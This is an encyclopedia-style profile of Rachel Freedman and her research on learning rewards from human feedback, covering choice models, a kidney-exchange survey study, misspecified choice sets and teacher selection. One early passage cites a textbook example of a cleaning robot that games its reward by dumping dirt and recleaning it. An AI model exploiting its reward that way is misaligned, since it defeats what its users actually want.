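# Rachel Freedman: career and research on learning from human feedback

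## Career from Duke to Berkeley, and the basics of reward learning

Rachel Freedman is an artificial intelligence researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. She works there with the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. Her main subject is reward learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they choose, say or do, so that no programmer has to specify the goal in advance. This is difficult because people make mistakes, know more about some things than others, and disagree about values. Most of Freedman's papers are about how a learning system should handle one of these difficulties.

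### Education and first jobs

Freedman studied for her bachelor's degree at Duke University from 2013 to 2017. She designed her own major, which she named "Artificial Intelligence Systems" and which combined computer science, neuroscience and philosophy, according to her homepage. In her July 2024 CV, she explains that she wanted interdisciplinary perspectives on AI. A Robertson Scholarship let her also take classes at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and she spent 2015–2016 at Oxford as a visiting student in computer science and philosophy. There she co-founded and ran a student society on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. According to CHAI's *Our People* directory, the society met at the Future of Humanity Institute, then an Oxford research centre on such questions.

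She began doing research in her last year at Duke, in the Moral AI group. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supervised her, and she worked with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg. For her year-long thesis project, she adapted the algorithm of a kidney exchange, which matches patients with living donors, to reflect the public's moral judgements.

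She then spent 2017 to 2019 outside research, as a software engineer and consultant at Galatea Associates in London, where she built position-keeping and regulatory compliance systems for financial institutions. She had worked in industry once before, as a software engineering intern at Microsoft in the summer of 2015.

### Doctoral work at Berkeley

Freedman began a PhD in artificial intelligence at Berkeley in the autumn of 2019. Her adviser was Russell, who wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. Freedman also worked with Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who studies how people and robots interact, which led to an early paper on how a learner can misread human choices. In 2023 she visited David Krueger's group at Cambridge to work on causal confusion in reward learning, which occurs when a system mistakes something that merely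 tends to accompany good outcomes for what people value.

By then she was supervising younger researchers. Peter Barnett and Oliver Daniels-Koch each interned at CHAI in 2022–2023 and wrote a workshop paper with her. In 2023 she took on Henry Papadatos, a master's student at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland. Since 2022 she has advised people on careers in AI safety as a contractor for the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Her CV lists technical feedback on reports for the United Nations and the World Economic Forum, and on Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*.

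Freedman wrote on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, that OpenAI gave her and some other outside researchers access to GPT-4 before its release (*All of Rachel Freedman's Comments + Replies*). She estimated that the programme included perhaps five to ten people, and said they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covered even the programme's existence. OpenAI later released them from it. She acknowledged that she had no proof beyond her own word. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thought the researchers probably had less access than OpenAI's own employees.

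Freedman had a grant from the funding platform Manifund in 2023 and was a fellow of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that backs emerging technologies, in 2024. Her Foresight profile lists a talk she gave at one of its events that year, "Aligning AI to Multiple Principals"; a principal is someone on whose behalf a system acts. On 30 November 2024, CHAI published *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow*. The fellowship gives financial support to doctoral students who study how AI systems and people can cooperate. In January 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* listed sixteen fellows chosen from 177 applications.

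Her CV of July 2024 gave 2025 as the expected date of her doctorate, but later records still list her as a student. Her homepage did so in March 2026, and in September 2026 CHAI listed her among its graduate students with the dates "Fall 2019 - Present". Neither is strong evidence alone, because both texts are old, and the CHAI biography still describes a 2020 journal article as forthcoming. However, CHAI does maintain the directory, which has a separate section for alumni and includes a student who started in autumn 2025. The newest dated item is a paper she wrote alone, Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, which she submitted on 5 May 2026 under a Berkeley affiliation and last revised on 22 October. The latest records therefore list her as a doctoral student at Berkeley in autumn 2026, and none of these sources mentions a finished dissertation or a new post.

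### Learning a reward function from people

Much of AI research describes a goal as a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is. Some of Freedman's papers call this a "utility function". In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. This works well when someone can write the rule down, as with the score in a video game, but nobody can do that for most things people care about. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it picks up. The robot can earn a lot of reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

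Reward learning replaces the hand-written rule with a reward function fitted to evidence of what people prefer. The fitted function is called a reward model. In Freedman's papers, a "teacher" is whoever supplies the evidence. Teachers can give it in many forms, but they usually compare two options and choose the better one, which people find easier than putting a number on each.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, is the best-known use of the idea. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many picks, the developers fit a reward model to predict them. Training needs far more judgements than people could supply, so the reward model scores answers that no person has looked at. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

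The result of reward learning depends on who gives the feedback and when. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), by Freedman, Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, describes the dominant practice as collecting one fixed batch of comparisons, fitting the reward model to it, and then deploying a system trained on that model. Some researchers have argued for collecting feedback continually, but most deployed systems have used a fixed batch. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers during ChatGPT's training, and users had no way to give the same kind of feedback afterwards. Freedman therefore asked in a forum exchange whether ChatGPT had in effect adopted the contractors' values and applied them in its conversations with everyone else. She contrasted this with assistance games, a framework that CHAI researchers developed, in which the machine keeps updating its estimate of what its user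 wants for as long as it runs.

A learner can also track its uncertainty about the reward function by assigning probabilities to many candidates and choosing the action with the highest expected reward across them. Freedman has pointed out that this is mathematically the same as maximising one reward function, the average of the candidates. The average is less likely to be wildly wrong than an extreme candidate, but the system is still optimising a single fixed target.

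### How a choice becomes a number

A comparison says which option a teacher picked. To get from picks to a reward function, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is:

Pr(i preferred to j) = exp(βU(i)) / (exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j)))

Here U(i) and U(j) are the rewards of the two options, and exp is the exponential function. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. Researchers call a teacher who fits this formula "Boltzmann-rational", after the physicist whose equation has the same form. When β is 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952.

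Dividing top and bottom by exp(βU(i)) gives a form that is easier to read:

Pr(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(i) − U(j))))

The probability of choosing the better option depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. As the gap widens, this probability approaches 1. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) builds its method on this property. In this model, people make mistakes mostly when the options are nearly as good as each other.

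Suppose an apple is worth 8 to someone and a banana 2, the values in an example from *Active teacher selection for reward learning*. The gap is 6, and the formula gives these results for teachers of different reliability:

| β | Chance of picking the apple | Times the banana wins in 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 3,543 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 474 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 25 |

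At β = 0 the teacher is tossing a coin, and the learner finds out nothing however many questions it asks.

The learner uses the formula in reverse to infer rewards from choices. If a teacher picks i over j a fraction P of the time, the gap in reward is (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P)), where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, if a teacher with β = 0.1 picks the apple 65% of the time, the inferred gap is about 10 × 0.6 = 6, which matches the true gap. Real datasets rarely contain the same comparison thousands of times, so the learner looks for the reward function that makes the full set of recorded picks most probable. In her 2026 paper, Freedman does this with β set to 1 and adds a small penalty on extreme values so that there is always exactly one best answer.

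Inferring rewards from choices requires a value for β, which the choices alone cannot determine. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a careful teacher with mild preferences is indistinguishable from a careless teacher with strong ones. Researchers usually get around this by assuming a single teacher whose β is known.

When there is only one teacher, a wrong β does little harm. Suppose the learner assumes β = 1 for the teacher whose β is 0.1. It will estimate the reward gap between apple and banana as 0.6 instead of 6. But it will shrink every other gap tenfold too, so it will still rank the options, and any gambles between them, in the same order. The error matters only when the learner has to weigh reward against something on a different scale, such as the price of asking another question.

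With two teachers, assuming the wrong β can lead the learner to make a worse choice. Suppose we add a cherry, worth 1. The careless teacher (β = 0.1) compares apples with bananas, a reliable one (β = 1) compares bananas with cherries, and the learner assumes β = 1 for both. It concludes that an apple is worth 0.6 more than a banana and a banana 1 more than a cherry, although the first gap is actually six times the second. If the learner then has to choose between a certain banana and an even chance of an apple or a cherry, it takes the banana, because it estimates that the gamble is worth 0.2 less. In fact, the gamble is worth 4.5 on average and the banana 2. Each teacher answered exactly as the model predicts for their own β, and the mistake came from pooling their answers as if one person had given them.

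Developers nonetheless normally pool feedback from large and varied populations. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* therefore describes the single-teacher assumption as a core limitation of reward learning. The paper reports that annotators disagree 23 to 37 percent of the time. A low β can describe the disagreement that comes from carelessness, but the formula has no term for differences in knowledge or values, because every teacher in it shares the same U.

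Another difficulty arises even with one teacher, because the formula treats errors as random. Random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, and Freedman has written that uniform noise "actually isn't much of a problem". The trouble starts, she writes, when people err in a consistent direction that the system does not know about. A teacher who is impressed by long answers will keep choosing them, and more data will only strengthen the system's inference that length is good. This is an example of misspecification, the term researchers use for a mismatch between how a system assumes people produce feedback and how they actually produce it. In Freedman's view, even slight misspecification can lead a system to infer the wrong values. When she spoke at Stanford in 2024, CHAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024) gave examples that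 included a mistaken assumption about which options people were choosing between, and the "expertise problem" that arises with several teachers.

Freedman has described two ways to respond to misspecified models of how people choose. One is to keep improving the models, using cognitive science or more learning. The other is to build systems that cope when the model is wrong, for instance by staying uncertain about which model of people is right. She leans towards the second. Eliminating misspecification seems to her "categorically impossible" without simulating whole human minds, which she added would bring its own problems.

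## A kidney exchange that reflects public judgements

Freedman's Duke thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017), grew into a paper with Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong, Conitzer and John Dickerson, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. She presented it in 2018 at AAAI, a leading AI conference, where it received an honourable mention for outstanding student paper. The journal version, *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), gives the fullest account.

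### How a kidney exchange works

Many people who need a kidney have a willing donor who is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets two such pairs swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. Three or four pairs can also swap in a loop. Exchanges rarely allow longer loops, because all the operations have to happen at the same time. Otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney. A donor with no patient of their own can also start a chain, in which each patient's donor gives to the next patient.

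Each possible transplant has a weight, and software searches for the set of non-overlapping loops and chains with the highest total weight. In the US exchange, a committee chooses the weights through a process that Freedman and her co-authors call opaque and ad hoc. If every weight is 1, the software finds the set with the most transplants.

Several sets of swaps can tie for the largest number of transplants. Suppose Ana has blood type A and a donor with type B, while Ben and Bruno both have type B and donors with type A. Ana can swap with either man, but her donor can give only one kidney. Either swap produces two transplants, and which man gets a kidney depends on details of the software. The team wanted public judgements to settle ties like this one.

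### Two surveys

The team recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked 100 people to imagine that a country was writing a new policy for allocating kidneys. Each person named four patient attributes that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and dropped anything the US algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility.

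Age came top, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Health conditions that people think of as controllable, such as those linked to diet or drug use, came next (53 to 5), followed by other health conditions unrelated to kidney disease (44 to 9). Support then dropped to 18 for having dependents, so the team kept only the top three. They acknowledged that the instructions had used age as an example, which probably inflated its count. Because the question was open-ended, people also listed only the factors that came to mind, and more of them might have accepted criminal record as a factor if asked about it directly.

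Another 289 people then chose between hypothetical patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These traits make eight profiles and 28 pairs. Every participant judged all 28 pairs, which gave 8,092 choices. The survey took seven minutes on average.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
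|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

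Participants held heavy drinking against a patient more than they did a past cancer.

### From choices to a matching

The scores in the last column come from the Bradley–Terry model, which the team wrote in this form:

P(i preferred to j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

This is the choice formula from the previous section with β set to 1 and each score p equal to exp(U). The team fitted the eight scores to all the choices and set the top score to 1. The model gives the top profile a 1 / 1.236, or 81%, chance of being chosen over the runner-up.

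A profile's score reflects how likely a randomly chosen participant is to favour it, not how much that patient's life matters. Freedman and colleagues warn that the top score does not make saving that patient four times as important as saving the patient ranked second. If everyone thought one patient had a very slightly better claim than another, the first would win every comparison, and the model would give the two very different scores.

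The matching algorithm first gives every transplant a weight of 1 and finds Q, the largest number of patients it can match. It then runs again with the scores as weights, but must still match at least Q patients. The scores therefore only break ties, and a three-way swap always takes priority over a two-way swap, whoever the patients are. The team chose this rule because participants had only compared one patient with another, so their answers could not show whether one patient should come before two.

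Suppose that Ben is 70, rarely drank and is otherwise healthy, while Bruno is 30, drank heavily and has skin cancer in remission. Ana has the top profile. Both matchings have two transplants, so Q = 2 and the scores decide:

- Ana and Ben: 1.000 + 0.070 = 1.070
- Ana and Bruno: 1.000 + 0.036 = 1.036

Ben gets the kidney, although he is 40 years older.

### The simulated effect on patients

The team tested the algorithm on a simulated exchange modelled on the US one, with pairs joining and leaving each day. They ran it and a standard algorithm, which broke ties arbitrarily, 20 times each for five simulated years. Both matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every profile at about that rate, while the new one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one.

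Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, where the patient has type O, the donor has type AB, or both. These pairs get few chances of a match, so losing a tie hurts them more. Other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms.

When the team replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the results barely changed. This makes sense for a choice like the one between Ben and Bruno, where only the order counts. The sizes of the scores can matter when two matchings differ by more than one patient. For example, saving patients with the top and bottom profiles has a higher total than saving two patients with the second-ranked profile under the original scores (1.003 against 0.472), but a lower total under the evenly spaced weights (1.993 against 1.998). In the simulations, such cases made little difference to who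 was matched overall. The warning about what the scores mean therefore matters less when they only break ties than it would if they were used to weigh one life against two.

### Whether lay judgements should count

Freedman and colleagues agree that Mechanical Turk workers are not an obvious choice to decide who gets a kidney. They describe the study as a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. A real system would need to use more than two values for age and give patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff a say. Whoever made the judgements should also have expert advice, for instance on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

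But they doubt that expertise can settle the matter, since medical training does not seem especially helpful for judging how much it should count that a patient has small children. The Outline's *Should AI Decide Who Gets a Kidney* reported the researchers' reply that panels of human experts already give older, sicker patients lower priority. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the present system is neutral, but it doesn't show that a survey would do better.

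Freedman's participants spent about 15 seconds on each choice, but lay people can also take part in more demanding ways. A talk published by Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, describes the ten-year effort to rewrite the algorithm that determines who gets a kidney in the United States. The speaker presents it as proof that meaningful lay involvement is possible.

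The team defends its method partly by pointing out that people chose the attributes as well as judging the patients. Programming a moral theory into a computer means picking one of many contested theories, and a simple rule such as "minimise harm" could have disastrous results. A system that learns only from examples may copy people's prejudices and be unable to give reasons. In her thesis, Freedman called her method "bottom-up", meaning that it learned from examples. The journal paper describes it as a hybrid because the attributes limit what the system can learn. For example, most participants thought race should not count, so the patient descriptions left it out. The team concedes that subtler bias could still get in.

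Sinnott-Armstrong and the philosopher Joshua Skorburg took the idea further in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, which proposes a multi-step hybrid method for avoiding errors caused by ignorance, confusion and bias, with kidney allocation as the test case. Members of the public seem to want a more modest role for AI. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. Thirteen thought AI could be useful there, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with significant human oversight.

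### One score for many people

The model estimates that 66% of participants would choose Ben and 34% would choose Bruno, but the algorithm chooses Ben every time. The minority therefore has no influence on the result, and patients like Bruno lose every tie of this kind.

Freedman made this criticism herself after moving to Berkeley. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), she argued that a single set of scores wrongly assumes people broadly agree. Using the same survey data, she estimated how the importance people place on age, drinking and cancer varies across the population. Whenever a pair joined the simulated exchange, her algorithm drew one set of views at random from that range and used it to rate the patients the pair's donor could help. The donor's own opinions were not used. Common views still decided most ties, with minority views deciding the rest.

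She judged the results by each recipient's rank among the eight profiles, according to the views drawn for that donor. The median rank was 3.24 for the new algorithm, 3.66 for the single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities, where lower is better. All three matched about 62% of patients. The comparison favours the new algorithm because it optimises for the same views used to calculate the ranks, while the other two don't use those views. The new algorithm also makes a patient's chances depend partly on a random draw, so two patients with identical profiles and equally good matches available can fare differently. Freedman later turned to voting rules, another way to combine judgements.

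### Whether people's answers are stable

Each participant in the original survey saw each pair of patients only once, so the data cannot separate disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person's answers over time. Schaich Borg, Conitzer and Sinnott-Armstrong later worked with other colleagues to measure this inconsistency.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed 52 participants in the larger of their two experiments. People gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on easy cases, but departed from it 12 to 14% of the time on contested ones, mostly when the two patients seemed about equally deserving to them. Haste does not seem to explain these departures, since people took longer over them than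 over their usual answers.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible comparisons, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement came from the fitting, because even a perfectly consistent rule scored only 89%. Freedman's survey did not check whether people's answers changed over time, and Boerstler and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such surveys to set policy on something as serious as kidney allocation.

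How much this damages her scores depends on how people's answers change. If people on both sides of a question waver equally often, the majority shrinks but remains a majority, so the ranking stays the same, though a near-even split is still hard to judge. Errors in a consistent direction do more harm, and outside influence can cause them. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues gave participants a made-up "AI" assessment of their moral outlook. Participants described as caring more about life expectancy then favoured patients with more years to gain.

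Some changes may also be improvements. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues followed 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. Nearly half were in groups that tended to rely on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a system should probably follow their earlier answers. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, which is a reason to follow the later ones. Choices alone can't show which, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

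The interviewers did ask for reasons, and the answers raised doubts about the models too. Half of the 20 interviewees used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum of attributes does not capture, and four changed their minds as they talked. Keswani and colleagues count Freedman's paper among the work that relies on such sums. The criticism applies only partly to her simulations, because each of the eight profiles had its own score, so the team did not have to assume that the attributes add up. A real exchange would need some formula for combining attributes, because eight attributes with five values each make 390,625 profiles, too many to score one by one.

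## Learning from teachers who err and differ in expertise

Participants in the kidney survey saw both patients on a screen, so the researchers knew which option each person had turned down. A robot that learns by watching people often has to guess what else they could have done. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when the robot guesses wrong.

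### Wrong assumptions about the options

Their example is a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

The error enters through the choice formula, which for more than two options becomes:

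Pr(c chosen from C) = exp(βU(c)) / (sum of exp(βU(c′)) for every c′ in C)

C is the choice set, meaning all the options the person could have picked. If the shopper saw only the flashy pack, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the probability is 1 whatever the shopper values, and the purchase is no evidence of their tastes. But suppose the robot wrongly puts both packs in C and sets β to 1. It starts out thinking it equally likely that the flashy pack is worth 2 more to the shopper than the plain one, or 2 less. The purchase has an 88% chance in the first case and a 12% chance in the second, so the robot becomes 88% sure that the shopper prefers the worse deal.

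To measure the harm, the researchers simulated a robot crossing four grids of 20 by 20 squares. It earned reward for reaching the far corner, and its reward also depended on lava crossed and time taken. The robot was given the goal's value, but had to infer the values of lava and time from a route that a simulated person demonstrated. The person always showed the best route in their own choice set. The researchers drew pairs of real and assumed choice sets at random, which gave 24 cases for each class of mismatch. "Regret" is the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set instead of the right one, so a negative number means the mistake helped.

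| Class | Options the robot assumed | Could the person pick the best option in either set? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real ones, plus extras | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the real ones, plus extras | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real ones, plus extras | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the real ones, plus extras | No | 2.059 |

The table leaves out cases where the person does something the robot's assumption rules out. The robot can then detect that the assumption is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour.

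The median regret was zero in every class, because most mismatches did not change the robot's route. B3's average regret was nine times B2's, but a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the B3 total.

The disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes. In one example, the person has only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the other bad route and assumes the person turned down several shorter routes with less lava. It infers that the person likes lava and long journeys, which is the opposite of the truth. In B2 this can happen only if the person had just one option, as the peanut shopper did.

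A1 and A2 had exactly opposite effects. In both classes the person picks the same option from the real set as from the assumed one, so swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero if each mismatch is as likely as its mirror image. But there is no reason to expect real mistakes to balance like this, since people overlook options for systematic reasons.

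The researchers also simulated a realistic blind spot. People may take the word "goal" to mean the place where they must finish, so the simulated person considered only routes that ended there. The robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether. This small error produced a regret of 0.666, about three times the B2 average.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot err towards assuming more options, which makes B3 less likely and A2 more likely. This should prevent some of the worst errors but can cause others, since the robot went wrong with both the peanut shopper and the person who fixated on the goal by assuming too many options. The researchers also propose that the robot could check its assumptions with the person when a choice looks unrealistic.

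Freedman and nine co-authors wrote *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 workshop paper on assistance games. In such a game, the machine's best strategy can be to ask a question only when it needs the answer. Later work has tried to make these games easier to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses them at larger scale, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games.

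### Teachers with specialities

Someone who is reliable on one kind of question may be unreliable on another. For example, a person trained to judge summaries of Reddit posts may do worse with news articles. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) modelled this by letting β depend on the question. Each of their four simulated teachers was reliable within a speciality and answered more randomly the further a question fell outside it.

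They used PEBBLE, a leading RLHF algorithm at the time, to train two simulated robots on these teachers' feedback, one to balance a pole on a cart and the other to walk. PEBBLE treats all feedback alike, so the researchers compared picking a teacher at random with always picking the one with the highest β for the question. Choosing the expert raised the average final score from 396 to 756 for balancing and from 259 to 890 for walking. Each average covers only five runs, and the walking result is much more reliable because the balancing scores had a standard deviation of over 330 under both methods.

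Some questions fall outside everyone's speciality, such as a comparison between two clips of very different behaviour. The researchers tried to avoid these by asking about similar clips. That raised the walking score further, to 950, but cut the balancing score to 580, possibly because comparing near-identical clips reveals little. When they also favoured questions on which the reward model's predictions were uncertain, both tasks scored well (939 for walking and 794 for balancing).

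These experiments show how much a system could gain from knowing who is expert in what, but the researchers gave it that knowledge. A real system would have to work out people's expertise from their answers while also learning what they value. Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that their early attempts suggested this was hard. They were also unsure whether progress would make AI safer overall, though they expected the net effect to be positive. Better reward models could help prevent catastrophic mistakes in specialised fields such as nuclear engineering, but could also speed up the development of dangerous systems.

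### When a less reliable teacher is more informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* explains why always asking the most reliable teacher is not the best policy, even when the system knows every teacher's β. A teacher who never makes mistakes reveals which option is better but not by how much. How often a less reliable teacher makes mistakes also indicates the size of the difference, because mistakes are more common when the options are close in value.

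Suppose a system knows that one option is better than another, but not whether the gap in utility is 3 or 1. The choice formula gives these chances that a teacher picks the better option:

| Teacher's β | If the gap is 3 | If the gap is 1 | Questions needed to tell the gaps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | More than anyone could ask |
| 1 | 95.3% | 73.1% | About 16 |
| 0.01 | 50.75% | 50.25% | About 40,000 |

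As a rough guide, the last column gives the number of answers at which the two percentages are two standard errors apart (a standard error is the typical size of a sampling error). With β = 50 and a gap of 1, the teacher makes a mistake about once in 5 billion trillion answers. With β = 0.01, the teacher makes many mistakes, but nearly as many when the gap is 3 as when it is 1. The most informative teacher therefore has a β between these two values.

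For each question, the method in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* selects the teacher whose answer is expected to leave the learner's belief closest to the truth. It looks one step ahead, calculating for each teacher how likely each answer is and the average error in the learner's belief after updating on it.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated task in which the learner had to learn how much people cared about a restaurant's cleanliness, its spiciness and whether it was vegan-friendly. There were 21 teachers, with β spread evenly from 0 to 4, and the learner asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs. The method beat picking teachers at random, always asking the teacher with β = 1 and always asking the most rational teacher. It favoured reliable teachers at first, when the learner was working out which features people liked, and less reliable ones later, when the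 learner was refining its estimate of how much each feature mattered.

All of this depends on knowing β, since choices alone cannot separate a small gap from a careless teacher.

### Deciding when to ask, and whom

The restaurant learner only asked questions, but a deployed system also has a job to do, and asking takes time and money. *Active teacher selection for reward learning*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2026, combines asking questions and doing the job in a single problem, which Freedman and her co-authors call a hidden utility bandit.

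A standard bandit problem resembles a row of slot machines. Each "arm" pays out at an unknown average rate, and the player has to balance trying different arms against using the one that looks best. In a hidden utility bandit, the player sees what comes out of the machine but not what it is worth. The problem consists of:

- items, each with a utility that the system cannot see
- arms, each of which produces items with fixed but unknown probabilities
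- teachers, each with a known β and a known price per question, who all share the same utility function
- a discount factor γ, which makes later reward count for less

At each step the system either pulls an arm and earns the hidden utility of the item it yields, or asks a teacher, at a cost, to compare two randomly chosen items. The system aims to maximise the expected total of γᵗuₜ, where uₜ is the utility or cost at step t. This is a kind of assistance game, but it is much easier to solve because the teachers answer only when asked and follow a fixed rule.

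The paper's solution, active teacher selection (ATS), treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for making a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden. Here, the items' utilities and the arms' probabilities are hidden. ATS keeps many weighted guesses about them and reweights the guesses after each observation. Before each move, it simulates many possible futures in which it pulls various arms or asks various teachers and updates its guesses on the results. When a simulated future gets too long to explore in detail, ATS estimates the remaining reward by assuming that it will keep pulling whichever arm looks best at that point. After the simulations, it takes the action that led to the highest average reward.

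Asking a question is therefore worthwhile only if the answer might change later choices enough to make up for the cost and the lost turn. With enough simulations, ATS's choice approaches the best possible one given the available information, but the researchers have no guarantee for a limited number of simulations and relied on experiments instead.

### Recommending papers

The main test used a system that recommends a conference to a student, who then reads a paper from that conference. The system doesn't know how relevant each type of paper is, but can spend a day asking a professor to compare two types. In the example below, benchmark papers are worth 5 and theory papers 1, and the best conference depends on whether application papers are worth 8 or 6.

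| Conference | Application papers | Benchmark papers | Theory papers | Average relevance if application = 8 | Average relevance if application = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The order of the three types is the same in both cases, so the system has to determine whether the gap between application and benchmark papers is 3 or 1. The three professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* points out that the professor with β = 0.01 can sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50. This is true in principle, but the earlier table shows that it would take tens of thousands of questions to benefit. A professor with β near 1 would have been far more useful.

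The researchers compared ATS with "naive" methods, which represented the usual fixed-batch approach to RLHF. The naive methods mixed random recommendations and questions for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, then settled on whichever conference looked best. Each method ran 25 times on each of 20 versions of this task, with 1,000 steps per run. Both ATS and the naive methods usually found the best conference, recommending it about twice as often as picking conferences at random would. ATS earned the highest discounted reward and estimated the relevance scores most accurately.

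Two choices put the naive methods at a disadvantage. The researchers had them rely on the professor with β = 0.01, whose answers are almost random. The task also used a discount factor of 0.99, which puts 63% of the total weight on the first 100 steps, so a long fixed period of exploration greatly reduces the discounted reward. A naive method that briefly queried the professor with β = 50 would have been a stronger baseline.

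The evidence that choosing the teacher matters is better. When the researchers let ATS decide when to ask but assigned a professor at random, it received less reward and typically failed to find the best conference. When they increased the penalty for each question, ATS asked fewer questions and took longer to find the best conference, but its overall reward fell only slightly.

### Testing vaccines

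The researchers also applied ATS to a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial. The arms were Vaccine A, Vaccine B and no vaccine, the items were patients' symptoms, and the "teachers" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test. Vaccine A was best, with an average utility of 7.5 per patient, compared with 5.75 for Vaccine B and 5.0 for no vaccine.

ATS identified Vaccine A with few tests. The naive methods also identified it but spent too much on testing. A baseline that chose among the three arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward than ATS, but never learned which vaccine was best. The researchers attributed its high reward to avoiding test costs. Each test cost at most 0.31, however, and testing lowered reward mainly because a step spent on it earned no utility from treating a patient. Random choice averages about 6.1 per step, so ATS must have given up enough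 early reward to cancel out its later advantage. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the trial's result is worth to future patients, which the reward did not include.

The case works better as an illustration than as a guide to real trials, partly because some of the inputs look wrong. The paper describes multiplying dollar prices by 0.05 to convert them to utility, but the listed costs match a factor of 0.005. The listed β for the PCR test is 2.54, and the utility gap between a patient with no symptoms and one with a fever is 7.5. With these values, the choice formula implies that the test would confuse the two about once in 190 million comparisons, which is far more accurate than any real test.

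### Estimating β, and who might lose out

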